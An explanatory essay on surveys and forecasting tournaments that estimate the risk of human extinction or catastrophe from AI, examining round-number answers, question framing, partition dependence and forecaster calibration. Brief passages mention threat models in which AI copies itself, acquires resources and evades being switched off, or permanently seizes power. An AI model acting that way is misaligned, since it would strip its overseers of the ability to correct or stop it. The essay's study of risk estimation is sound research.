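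Respondents in 2023 could have copied 5% from earlier results, but two findings count against this explanation. The invitation linked to earlier rounds, and the 2022 results had appeared in the New York Times, the Economist and Bloomberg. However, the median was already 5% in AI Impacts' first round, in 2016, when there were no earlier rounds to copy. Copying should also make 5% most popular among people who follow the subject, but it was the median among those who had barely thought about it and not among those who had thought about it a lot.

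Copying could still have added to an existing cluster of 5% answers. The share of respondents who gave 10% or more on the long-run question fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. Some people may have been drawn to the well-known 5% figure, or opinions may have changed. A better test would compare the share who answered exactly 5% in the rounds before and after the publicity.

If 5% is shorthand for "unlikely but not negligible", people should give the same answer whatever the details of the question. The median answer was 5% both for extinction or disempowerment at any time and for the next 100 years. But the share of respondents who answered 10% or more was 47% without the time limit and 41% with it, a difference that chance would produce only about one time in a hundred. At least some respondents were therefore paying attention to the time limit. Even identical answers would have been weak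 evidence for the shorthand idea, because people who think any such catastrophe would happen within 100 years should give the same answer to both questions.

The other prediction is that changing the response format should change the answers a lot. If 5% means "small", people offered a scale that includes 1%, 0.1% and 0.001% should often choose one of those values instead. Experiments with the public have found such shifts. Grace and colleagues accept that something similar might apply to their respondents, though they think expertise in AI and quantitative training may protect them. They add that people who had thought more about AI risk, and so had more practice with small probabilities, gave higher answers. This is only weak evidence against reading 5% as "small", since worry may have led those people to the subject. Nor can quantitative training protect respondents completely. When asked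 when AI would reach various milestones, about 200 of some 2,750 respondents entered probabilities that fell as the years went by, which is impossible because the chance that something has happened by a given date can't fall as the date gets later.

A follow-up question would help to settle whether 5% is shorthand for not knowing the chances. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and whether each answer was a good estimate or they didn't know the chances. Surveys of AI researchers could include the same follow-up. If those who answer 5% chose "didn't know" far more often than those who answer 2% or 20%, the shorthand explanation would look much more likely.

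The present evidence shows that people round their answers, and it rules out close agreement among them. The pattern can't have started with copying. Using 5% as shorthand may account for many of the 5% answers, particularly from people who had never considered the question, but it isn't needed to explain the median. If opinions range from zero to near certainty, with the middle somewhere in the single digits, and most people write round numbers, the median should be 5%.

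### Ten answers and three ways to combine them

The clusters and the long upper tail also affect any single number used to summarize the answers. Suppose ten people answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.3%. The median, mean and range are close to those for the general direct question, which had a mean of 16.2%.

If an outsider planned to pick one of the ten at random and adopt that person's probability, her own probability before picking would be the mean, 16.3%. The ten answers add up to 163 percentage points, and 120 of those come from the answers of 50% and 70%. If the person who wrote 50% meant only "no idea" and the outsider dropped that answer, the mean would fall to 12.6%, and the median would still be 5%. In the real data, at least one respondent in twenty answered 70% or more, and those answers contribute at least 3.5 percentage points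 of the 16.2% mean.

A less familiar method uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 5% corresponds to odds of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. To take the geometric mean of ten odds, multiply them together and take the tenth root, then turn the result back into a probability with

p = odds / (1 + odds).

This method works with ratios, so the difference between 0.1% and 1% counts about as much as the difference between 1% and 10%. The first difference barely affects an ordinary mean. Forecasters who care about small probabilities have reason to prefer ratios, since a 1% risk is ten times as large as a 0.1% risk.

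This method fails, however, when anyone answers 0%. That answer has odds of 0, and the method multiplies the odds together, so a single 0% makes the pooled estimate 0% regardless of the other answers. The usual fix is to replace each zero with a small positive number. In the example, replacing 0% with 0.1% gives pooled odds of 0.0454, or a probability of 4.3%. Replacing it with 0.01% gives 2.8%, and replacing it with one in a million gives 1.1%.

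The table shows how the results respond when a few of the answers change.

| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds, 0% read as 0.1% | Geometric mean of odds, 0% read as 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original ten | 5% | 16.3% | 4.3% | 2.8% |
| Both answers of 5% become 10% | 10% | 17.3% | 5.0% | 3.2% |
| The answer of 70% becomes 99% | 5% | 19.2% | 6.2% | 4.0% |

The median doubles when two people move from one round number to the next, a change that barely affects the other methods. If one pessimist becomes nearly certain of extinction, the median stays the same while the results of all the other methods rise. The median is therefore useful for limiting the effect of extreme answers, but it is a poor measure of small shifts near the middle, where the largest group of answers falls.

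For the AI surveys, the geometric mean would depend heavily on the value the analyst substitutes for answers of 0%. A quarter of respondents wrote 0% on the long-run question in 2022, so each tenfold reduction in the substituted value divides the pooled odds by about 1.8. One respondent might write 0% for anything below 2.5% because she rounds to the nearest five, and another might write it because she thinks the scenario is impossible, but the data don't show which reason applies.

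## Experiments on how the question is asked

Someone who thinks human extinction is very unlikely but possible could write 0%, 0.0001%, 1% or 5%, and how a survey asks the question may affect which number comes to mind. In the most striking test of this, members of the public lowered their estimates so much when the question was asked differently that a percentage from anyone, including an expert, may not show even the rough size of the risk they have in mind.

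### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

Ezra Karger and colleagues ran the test as an offshoot of their 2022 forecasting tournament and described it in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). They surveyed 912 college graduates recruited through the online platform Prolific, largely from the UK and the US according to Williams, who worked with the institute on the results. The graduates first estimated, as percentages, the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and from AI in particular.

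The researchers then showed people from the same pool a list of ten events with known probabilities. For example, a fair coin has a 1 in 2 chance of landing tails, a person has a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and a random newborn has a 1 in 10 million chance of becoming US president. This time the graduates had to fill in the X in "1-in-X chance".

| Median answer | Extinction from any cause by 2100 | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
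|---|---|---|
| As a percentage | 5% (1 in 20) | 2% (1 in 50) |
| As "1 in X", after ten examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |
| Size of the fall | 750,000 times | 600,000 times |

Both medians fell by nearly six orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but the ratio between them barely changed. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second, so the graduates' views on how AI compares with other dangers seem much more stable than their views on how large any of the dangers is.

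The cause of the fall is hard to identify because the second survey differed from the first in at least three ways. It added examples of very unlikely events, replaced percentages with odds, and went to people who had already answered the question once. A graduate who had first answered 2% could easily take the examples as a hint that 2% was too high.

Readers can also misread odds. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns against comparing risks in the "1 in X" form, because readers may judge by the size of X and think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500. For probabilities below 1%, where percentages need decimals, it recommends expected frequencies, such as 3 in 10,000. It also suggests giving a probability in more than one format. A survey could tell anyone who enters 5% that this means 1 in 20, and ask whether they want to change their answer.

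To find out how much the examples mattered, Karger's team removed the rarest events from the list and asked again. Several people chose the lowest number still on it, Karger told 80,000 Hours in September 2024. He said these people may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or may just be trying to convey that the risk is very low. Either way, their answer depends on the list, so there is no good reason to treat 1 in 30 million as a true belief that had been hidden by answering in percentages.

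### Whether an expert's 5% could hide a tiny number

The public's first estimate of AI extinction risk, 2%, lay between the medians of the tournament's superforecasters (0.38%) and its AI experts (3%). If reading about rare events such as lightning strikes can lower graduates' estimates from 2% to 1 in 30 million, it might also lower an expert's 3% or 5%. The AI Impacts survey, much like the first of Karger's surveys, asks for a percentage and gives no examples of rare events.

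Karger also describes someone far better informed than the average survey respondent who apparently meant 15% as an optimistic answer. An interviewer on a New York Times podcast asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. In Karger's paraphrase, she replied that she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a lower risk. When the interviewer asked if that meant zero, she said, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%."

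Asking people about extinction may inflate small probability estimates, whatever the question's format, because it makes them think about the event. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, explains that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible but give it too much weight once somebody makes them think about it.

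AI Impacts gives several reasons in its FAQ to doubt that any of this explains the 5%. A respondent whose real guess is 0.0001%, but who feels she should enter a whole number, would naturally enter 0 or 1 rather than 5. The rest of the distribution is also hard to explain if 5% means less than 1%. Either answers like 10% and 50% are confused as well, or the true distribution has many values above 10% and hardly any around 5%, which AI Impacts would find strange.

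The group adds that, to its knowledge, researchers have seen the effect only once, and that nobody has shown that the lower answers are more reliable. If examples of rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, those who think about AI risk a lot should already have come across such examples and given lower estimates. In the survey, their estimates were similar to other respondents' or somewhat higher.

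Polling gives the first argument some support. When the research organisation Rethink Priorities polled Americans, the most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, although the median was around 15%. Many people, then, do choose a number near the bottom of the scale when they mean "hardly any chance".

Karger's medians contradict this less than they seem to. At least half of the graduates first answered 2% or less, and at least half later answered 1 in 30 million or less. These could be largely the same people, in which case the graduates who began with 0, 1 or 2% changed their answers enormously, while those who began with 10% may hardly have changed theirs. Checking this would require the individual answers.

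The same reasoning shows how easily the researchers' median could fall. On the long-run question in 2023, 42% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes less than 5%. AI Impacts suspects that many of the answers of 0% and 1% would be better as tiny fractions of a percent and correctly points out that changing them wouldn't affect the median. But if everybody below 5% meant something like one in a million, another eight in every hundred respondents meaning the same would be enough to lower the median to that level. About 20 in every hundred wrote 5% or slightly more, so two fifths of them would have to think like Khan but choose a smaller number.

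That is a lot of confused respondents, but not an absurd number. The resulting distribution would have one large group that considers the catastrophe practically impossible and another that gives it 10% or more, which is quite believable on a subject this divisive. AI Impacts' argument from the high answers therefore supports those answers better than it supports the median. The mean would change much less than the median in this scenario. It would fall from 9% by only about one percentage point, because nearly all of it comes from people who answered 10% or more.

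The argument from prior thought is the weakest of the group's replies, since people may have thought about the risk because they were already worried. A fairer test would follow the same people over time. The tournament did this for a few months, and its AI experts lowered their median estimate of AI extinction risk from 6% to 3% while arguing about rare catastrophes. That change is far smaller than a 600,000-fold drop, but the tournament wasn't designed to test the effect of examples.

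No replication with AI researchers seems to have appeared. Karger said in the same 2024 interview that his team had not yet tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters. There are reasons to expect a smaller effect in both groups, since experts have often settled on a view beforehand and superforecasters work with probabilities all the time. But a smaller effect could still be large, since a drop of only a thousandfold would turn 5% into 1 in 20,000.

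The experiment shows that a percentage from the public can't be trusted to within a factor of ten, or even a thousand. AI Impacts has shown that the whole spread of expert answers is unlikely to come from people who actually believe the risk is tiny, but it hasn't shown that the median is reliable.

A better experiment could also test which format produces more accurate answers. Researchers can't check estimates of human extinction risk, but they can check estimates of an American's chance of dying from a bee sting against official statistics. Karger described a study, led by Pavel Atanasov, that puts questions of this kind in different formats and compares the answers with the real figures. Early data from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers. Morris mentions the option of asking only whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by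 lightning. In a comment on the same post, Stan Pinsent proposed asking for the order of magnitude first, such as between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, and then narrowing it down.

### An even split between five outcomes

Pinsent's method would have a side effect, because a list of ranges that runs down to 1 in a billion consists mostly of tiny probabilities, and people tend to spread their answers over whatever list they get. Decision researchers call this partition dependence. When people divide 100% between several options, they tend to start from an even split and adjust too little, so the result depends on how the questioner divides the possibilities. Someone who knows nothing about a five-horse race might give the grey horse a 20% chance, but give it closer to 50% if the form lists only "the grey horse" and "any other horse".

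A simple model describes this pull as a weighted average. With n options and a pull of strength w, where w lies between 0 and 1,

stated probability = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × belief.

The long-run question has five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Strong partition dependence would pull the average for each one close to 20%, an even split. In 2023 the means were, in that order, 23, 29, 21, 18 and 9%. Three of them are within three points of 20%, which may reflect partition dependence, but the mean for the worst outcome, at 9%, is the furthest from 20%.

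The model also limits the pull, because a belief can't be lower than zero. Someone who writes 5% for one of five options has a w of at most 5/20, or a quarter. If her w is a tenth, her 5% corresponds to a belief of about 3.3%. Someone who writes 0% has a w of zero. The 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues used much the same five outcomes, and Grace and colleagues list its medians as 20, 27, 16, 10 and 2%. At least half of those respondents wrote 2% or less for the worst outcome, which limits their w to a tenth. Partition dependence may have raised some of the answers to the long-run question, but it can't have produced the 5% by itself.

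The pull toward an even split could matter more for the direct questions about extinction or disempowerment. These questions don't list outcomes, but asking for a single probability implies two, that the catastrophe happens or that it doesn't, and an even split gives each 50%. The direct questions should therefore get higher answers than the long-run question, and they did, with a mean of 16.2% for the general version against 9% for extremely bad outcomes in the long-run question. With a pull of 0.24 and an average belief of 5.5%, the model reproduces both means.

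That close fit is not good evidence for the model. If everyone had a pull of 0.24, nobody could have answered less than 12% to the direct question, yet at least half of the respondents answered 5% or less. The model could still hold if most people feel no pull and a minority split their probability evenly across the options, but then nearly a quarter of respondents would have had to answer exactly 50%. The public data could be used to check whether that many did. A simpler explanation for the gap is that the long-run question included the milder option "on balance bad".

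To measure the effect properly, AI Impacts would have to vary the list at random. Half of the respondents could get the current five outcomes, and the other half could get seven, with "extremely bad" divided into human extinction, permanent disempowerment and other extremely bad outcomes. Respondents who spread their probability evenly over the list would give these three a total of 43%, compared with 20% for "extremely bad" on the five-outcome list. If the total hardly rose, partition dependence would be a minor problem, and the survey would also have separate figures for extinction and disempowerment.

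Naming a particular cause may have a related effect. Respondents gave higher answers on average to the question about losing control of AI than to the broader question that includes it. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, compares this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story to be more likely than a vaguer one that contains it. He also wonders whether mentioning loss of control might bias people or might alert them to something they hadn't been thinking about. The lower answers are better if it biases them and the higher ones are better if it alerts them, but the survey doesn't show which is happening.

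### Seventeen years or thirty-four

AI Impacts' surveys show directly that wording affects AI researchers. Their forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive depend heavily on how the surveys ask for them.

The organisers randomly assigned respondents to one of two formats. One group gave the probability that HLMI would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other group gave the number of years until that probability would reach 10, 50 and 90%. The organisers could then fit a curve of rising probability to each person's three answers, average the curves and find when the average reaches 50%. Two groups with the same views should produce roughly the same curve.

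In 2023, the two question formats produced different forecasts. The group given fixed years and asked for probabilities reached 50% after 34 years, while the group given fixed probabilities and asked for years reached it after 17. The fixed-years format also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022, so the difference was not an accident of one sample.

An even bigger gap appeared between two milestones that sound almost the same. The combined forecasts in 2023 gave a 50% chance by 2047 of HLMI, meaning machines that outdo human workers at every task, but a 50% chance only by 2116 of "full automation of labor", meaning machines that outdo them in every occupation. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so full automation should come before HLMI or soon after it.

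| Question in the 2023 survey | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| HLMI, fixed probabilities | 17 |
| HLMI, fixed years | 34 |
| HLMI, both formats combined | 24 |
| Full automation of labor, both formats combined | 93 |

Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years between the HLMI and full automation forecasts in all three rounds. They don't know what causes it, but they mention two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before forecasting full automation, respondents had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a job that machines might never master could well lead respondents to give a later date. The HLMI question also covers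 the tasks in that job, but it doesn't prompt respondents to think of them.

thezvi calls the pair of dates senseless, and would treat 2047 as what the researchers think and 2116 as useful only for comparison with other rounds. That is a reasonable way to use the second number, but there is little basis for picking the first as the real opinion. The survey also asked people how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level ability since they started working in it. Projecting that progress forward gave a median of 19 years, which does support the earlier date. But the answers to the HLMI question alone vary by a factor of two with the format.

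These results weaken the idea that expertise protects people from framing effects. AI researchers know far more about AI progress than about human extinction, yet their forecasts of progress doubled when the question format changed and nearly quadrupled when they were asked about occupations instead of tasks. Extinction estimates might not change by the same factor, since years and probabilities behave differently. But if they did change by a factor of two, 5% could as easily have been 2.5% or 10%. Grace and colleagues similarly conclude that when seemingly unimportant changes in wording change the answers a lot, even the average answer to one question isn't an accurate guide.

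Some changes of wording have no clear effect. In 2023, half of the respondents to a question about AI safety research saw an extra example of such research, about bias in AI systems. The example made no difference to how many wanted society to give the field more priority. This may be because respondents had to say only whether the field should get more or less priority, not estimate a number.

### What has survived and what remains untested

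AI Impacts has asked about extremely bad outcomes in several ways, varying the specific outcome, the cause and the time limit. In every version, the median answer was 5% or 10%, a majority of respondents gave at least a 5% chance, and between 38% and 51% gave at least 10%. The belief that the risk is worth taking seriously therefore doesn't depend on one particular wording.

However, the four questions are less independent than they look. Every respondent saw the long-run question first, so someone who answered 5% could repeat it a few pages later without thinking again. All four also ask for a percentage and give no rare events for comparison. They differ in what they ask about but not in the form of the answer, and the public's estimates did not hold up when that form changed.

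AI Impacts has enough respondents to test how the wording of the question affects answers in its next round. It could randomly divide about 2,700 people into four groups of about 675, one for each combination of format (a percentage or "1 in X") and examples (rare events or none). Unlike Karger's follow-up, this design would separate the effect of the examples from that of the format, and each person would answer only once. A fifth group could see examples of likely events only, to test whether they raise the estimates.

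Until somebody does this, the share of researchers who answer 10% or more is more reliable than the median. Someone who answers 20% has probably not confused it with one in a million, though it is unclear what Khan meant by 15%. People who answer 5% or less are the most likely to change their answers, and the median depends on those answers.

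## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Respondents to the AI Impacts survey spent about 16 minutes on the whole questionnaire, and nobody asked them to explain their numbers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, participants wrote down their reasons, argued with people who disagreed, revised their forecasts and could earn money for being accurate or persuasive. If haste explains the survey's 5%, these more careful forecasters should have given different estimates. The superforecasters did, at 0.38%, but the experts' estimate was fairly close to 5%.

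### How to reward a forecast about 2100

The organisers recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The superforecasters had built their records in earlier tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within about two years. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, 15 studied threats to humanity in general, and the rest worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks.

Everyone began by forecasting alone. Superforecasters then worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, before the organisers formed mixed teams. In the last stage, each team could read another team's written case.

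Paying for accuracy works well on questions that resolve soon, because organisers can choose a penalty that makes honesty the best policy. A common choice is the squared error. Someone who reports a probability p pays (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. If her real belief is 30%, she expects to pay

0.3 × (1 − p)² + 0.7 × p²,

which is smallest when p is exactly 0.3.

Nobody can apply such a penalty to forecasts of extinction by 2100. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, a 2022 proposal by organisers of the tournament, warns that long-term debates tend to stall because nobody can reliably weigh the competing claims. The organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring for every forecast beyond 2030. Participants gave their own probability and predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer, and those who predicted these answers best scored highest.

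Scoring people on how well they predict the answers of well-informed people is meant to identify those who also understand the subject. But it directly rewards knowledge of other people, so if everybody shares a mistake, the top score goes to whoever predicts that mistake.

### What the two groups answered

The organisers asked about extinction, which they defined to include any fall in the world population below 5,000, and about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. These are the median forecasts for AI as the cause.

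| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe, 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts on existential risk in general gave a median of 4.75% for extinction from AI by 2100, higher than the AI experts and almost the same as the survey's 5%, even though their question left out disempowerment. The relative gap between the AI experts and the superforecasters is wider for earlier dates. The AI experts' median for extinction is eight times the superforecasters' for 2100, 37 times for 2050 and 200 times for 2030.

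The participants' briefing material listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI. Four of them were 5%, which may have drawn some participants towards that figure. But the superforecasters had the same list and their median was about 0.4%, so the list can't explain much by itself.

Recruitment is a bigger worry. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working on existential risk. People with that background are far from typical of AI researchers. The organisers also struggled to find experts willing to commit, and 51% of those who joined dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. So although more thought went into the 3% estimate, it is a weaker guide than the AI Impacts survey to the opinion of AI researchers as a whole.

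The organisers published 95% confidence intervals for the medians, and these look surprisingly narrow. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the superforecasters' median was 1% and the experts' was 6%. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that the upper limit for this question was only about twice the lower one for superforecasters, three times for experts and five times for the general existential-risk experts. These intervals show how much the median might change if the organisers recruited another group of the same kind. They don't show how unsure each forecaster was, or how far the group might be from the truth. They also get narrower when many forecasters give the same round number.

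The median is also less precise when the group is small. In a group of 29, a standard 95% interval for the median runs from the ninth-lowest answer to the twenty-first. For the 15 general experts, it runs from the fourth to the twelfth, which covers more than half the group's answers.

Among the fifth of participants who did best at reciprocal scoring, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts. This seems to favour the lower numbers, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, a small community who spend a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts' forecasts. The 0.24% is also just the middle answer from a group of five experts.

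### Answers a hundred billion times apart

Superforecasters disagreed widely about the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. Their median estimate was 0.38%, but the highest was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding the six superforecasters who answered exactly 0%. Among all participants, again excluding answers of 0%, the middle 90% of estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

The AI experts' estimates were somewhat closer together. All but two very low ones ranged from around one in a thousand to near certainty. For extinction by 2030, however, their estimates, too, spanned about ten orders of magnitude.

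Much of this disagreement comes from multiplying probabilities. The teams argued about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, whether it would be misaligned (pursuing aims its makers didn't intend), whether people would hand it control of critical systems, and whether it would have any plausible way of killing everyone. Suppose a forecaster treats these as four steps that must all happen and multiplies her probabilities. If she gives each one 10%, her estimate is 0.01%. Someone who gives each one 70% gets 24%. Their final estimates differ by a factor of 2,400, even though they differ on each step by a factor of seven, which is an ordinary disagreement between informed people.

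The strict definition of extinction further widens the spread of answers. Some teams argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard logistically, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Others replied that an AI needn't set out to kill anyone. It might use up resources that people need, or change the environment to suit itself, for instance by cooling the planet. A forecaster who finds the first argument convincing could expect AI to seize power permanently and still answer 0.01%, because enough people would survive. The same forecaster should give a high number on AI Impacts' question, which counts disempowerment.

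Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. A person's estimate for AI seems to partly reflect a general view of how fragile the world is.

Practice does not help forecasters estimate very small probabilities. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told 80,000 Hours that most of what researchers know about forecasting comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%. Forecasters can learn from experience that their 70% estimates should have been 60%, but they have no comparable experience from which to learn the difference between one in ten thousand and one in ten million, and confusing the two is an error by a factor of a thousand.

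### Four months of argument

The organisers paid participants to persuade each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views.

Karger and colleagues think this would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by the result. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everybody else was. The explanation fits these findings, but it doesn't show who was wrong, because sceptics who will never face a result in 2100 are just as free to ignore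 counterarguments.

Some participants blame the format. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement, one says that written comment threads were inadequate for such complicated topics and that he kept wanting to set up calls. Another recalls spending around 90 minutes on one initial forecast about pandemics. He also recalls waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting his own reasoning in the meantime. By the time superforecasters and experts met, many had been working for months and were running out of energy. With 59 questions to cover, few teams could have examined extinction from AI in much depth.

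In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an "adversarial collaboration" on AI risk, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It picked 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and had them concentrate on AI alone. Ezra Karger of the institute estimates that participants spent 50 to 100 hours on it. The institute reports that the concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

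Karger thinks the participants largely understood each other's arguments by the end, but their views converged very little. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025) presents the project as an exploration of the method's limits.

Its main aim was to find cruxes, events before 2030 that would make one side or the other change its mind. Karger told 80,000 Hours that even the best of these would be expected to close only about one percentage point of a gap of 20 points or more. One candidate was an independent body concluding that the best AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off. That would have raised the sceptics' estimate from about 0.1% to 1%. But they gave it only a 1% chance of happening, and if it didn't happen they would barely move, because

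0.1% = 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.091%.

A sceptic who expects uneventful years has almost no reason to change their estimate when those years are uneventful. Both sides can therefore see the same years pass without moving closer to agreement.

The groups agreed more closely on some other questions than on the headline one. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains. Over the next 1,000 years, the sceptics put the risk of a very bad outcome from AI at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. This category was broader than extinction, since it also covered AI halving the population along with a large drop in human wellbeing, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups. Even so, the sceptics' 30% is far higher than the 0.12% they gave for this century, so many of them apparently think the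 danger is real but a long way off.

### Scores on the questions that have resolved

The tournament also included questions about nearer-term events, partly to see whether people who forecast those accurately give higher or lower estimates of extinction risk. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall.

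The groups weren't equal on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
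| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. The four results are far from independent, because a general speed-up in AI drives all of them. If they count as a single event, the evidence favours the experts' forecasts by closer to 2 or 4 to 1 than the roughly 65 to 1 obtained by multiplying the four ratios together, which would require independent results.

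The experts also expected faster change than the superforecasters on the climate questions, but there they were wrong. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Both groups also expected far too much carbon capture from the air, the experts almost twice as much as the superforecasters. So the experts' success on AI may partly reflect a habit of expecting technology in general to move quickly, which made their forecasts less accurate on climate.

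The group that forecast AI progress more accurately also gave higher estimates of extinction risk. This pattern didn't hold across individuals: when the Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of various long-run risks, all the correlations were close to zero. That accuracy measure covers every resolved subject, including climate and nuclear weapons, so it can't rule out a link with skill at forecasting AI in particular. Four closely related AI results wouldn't be enough to establish one.

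A survey after the tournament gives a rough idea of how much the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate would rise if they accepted that they had underrated AI. Participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence, defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would exist by 2070. The 78 superforecasters who answered gave a median of 1%, up from 0.225% for the same people without the assumption. The median for about 20 AI experts rose from 2% to 6%.

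The Forecasting Research Institute describes the superforecasters' change as more than a quadrupling, but the follow-up question asked about human extinction without specifying AI as the cause. In the tournament, superforecasters had given 1% for extinction from all causes, and experts 6%, so people who took the wording literally may not have changed their minds at all. On either reading, the two groups' estimates still differ sixfold when both make the same assumption about when the technology arrives. So even if superforecasters are wrong about the speed of AI, correcting that alone would not raise their estimate to 5%.

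### Calibration where events are rare

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 5% likely happen about 5% of the time, and those they call 70% likely about 70% of the time. Checking this requires many resolved questions at each probability level, and a very large number when the probability is small.

It would take something like 100 independent questions to tell with reasonable confidence whether the experts' median for 2100 (3%) or the superforecasters' (0.38%) was more accurate, and human extinction is only one question. If each group gave its same forecast on 100 unrelated questions, the probability that none of the events happened would be about 5% if the experts were right and about 68% if the superforecasters were right. Testing a forecast of one in a million would take millions of questions.

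Ordinary scoring also does little to reward accuracy on very small probabilities. Under the squared-error penalty, someone who reports 3% when the right figure is 0.38% loses an extra 0.0007 on average, about the same as someone who reports 52.6% when the right figure is 50%. A superforecaster can therefore build an excellent record while being wrong by a factor of ten about every very unlikely event.

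The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030, and some will be informative. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. The extinction forecasts for 2030 won't be informative, because both groups' median forecasts put the chance of extinction by then near zero.

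The superforecasters' record still has some value. Habits such as starting from how often similar things have happened, and distrusting a vivid story, ought to help on any question. But on the tournament's short-run questions, individual participants failed to beat simple formulas that predicted no change or extended the current trend. Both formulas did well partly because so many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't occur. Forecasters who give such events low probabilities score well until one occurs, and if that event were extinction, nobody would be left to score them.

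Pooling the forecasts improved accuracy more than individual skill did. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical participant. This is some reason to give a group's median estimate of extinction risk more weight than any one member's. But pooling only helps when individual errors partly cancel, and nearly everyone had erred in the same direction on AI progress.

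### Slow and rapid progress

Since the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute has set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in repeated waves. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It uses the tournament's definition of a catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and includes no question about extinction.

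To address the disagreement over timing, the panel asks for separate forecasts under different scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Experts' median for a catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
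| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For 2050 and 2100, the panel's median estimate of the risk is five times as high under rapid progress. Optimists and pessimists explained this in much the same way, saying that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. The conclusion that risk rises with speed is much safer than the exact factor. All the later medians are round numbers, and a small shift among respondents could have turned the 2% into 3% and the fivefold difference into a threefold one. Respondents may also exaggerate the difference when asked about two contrasting futures.

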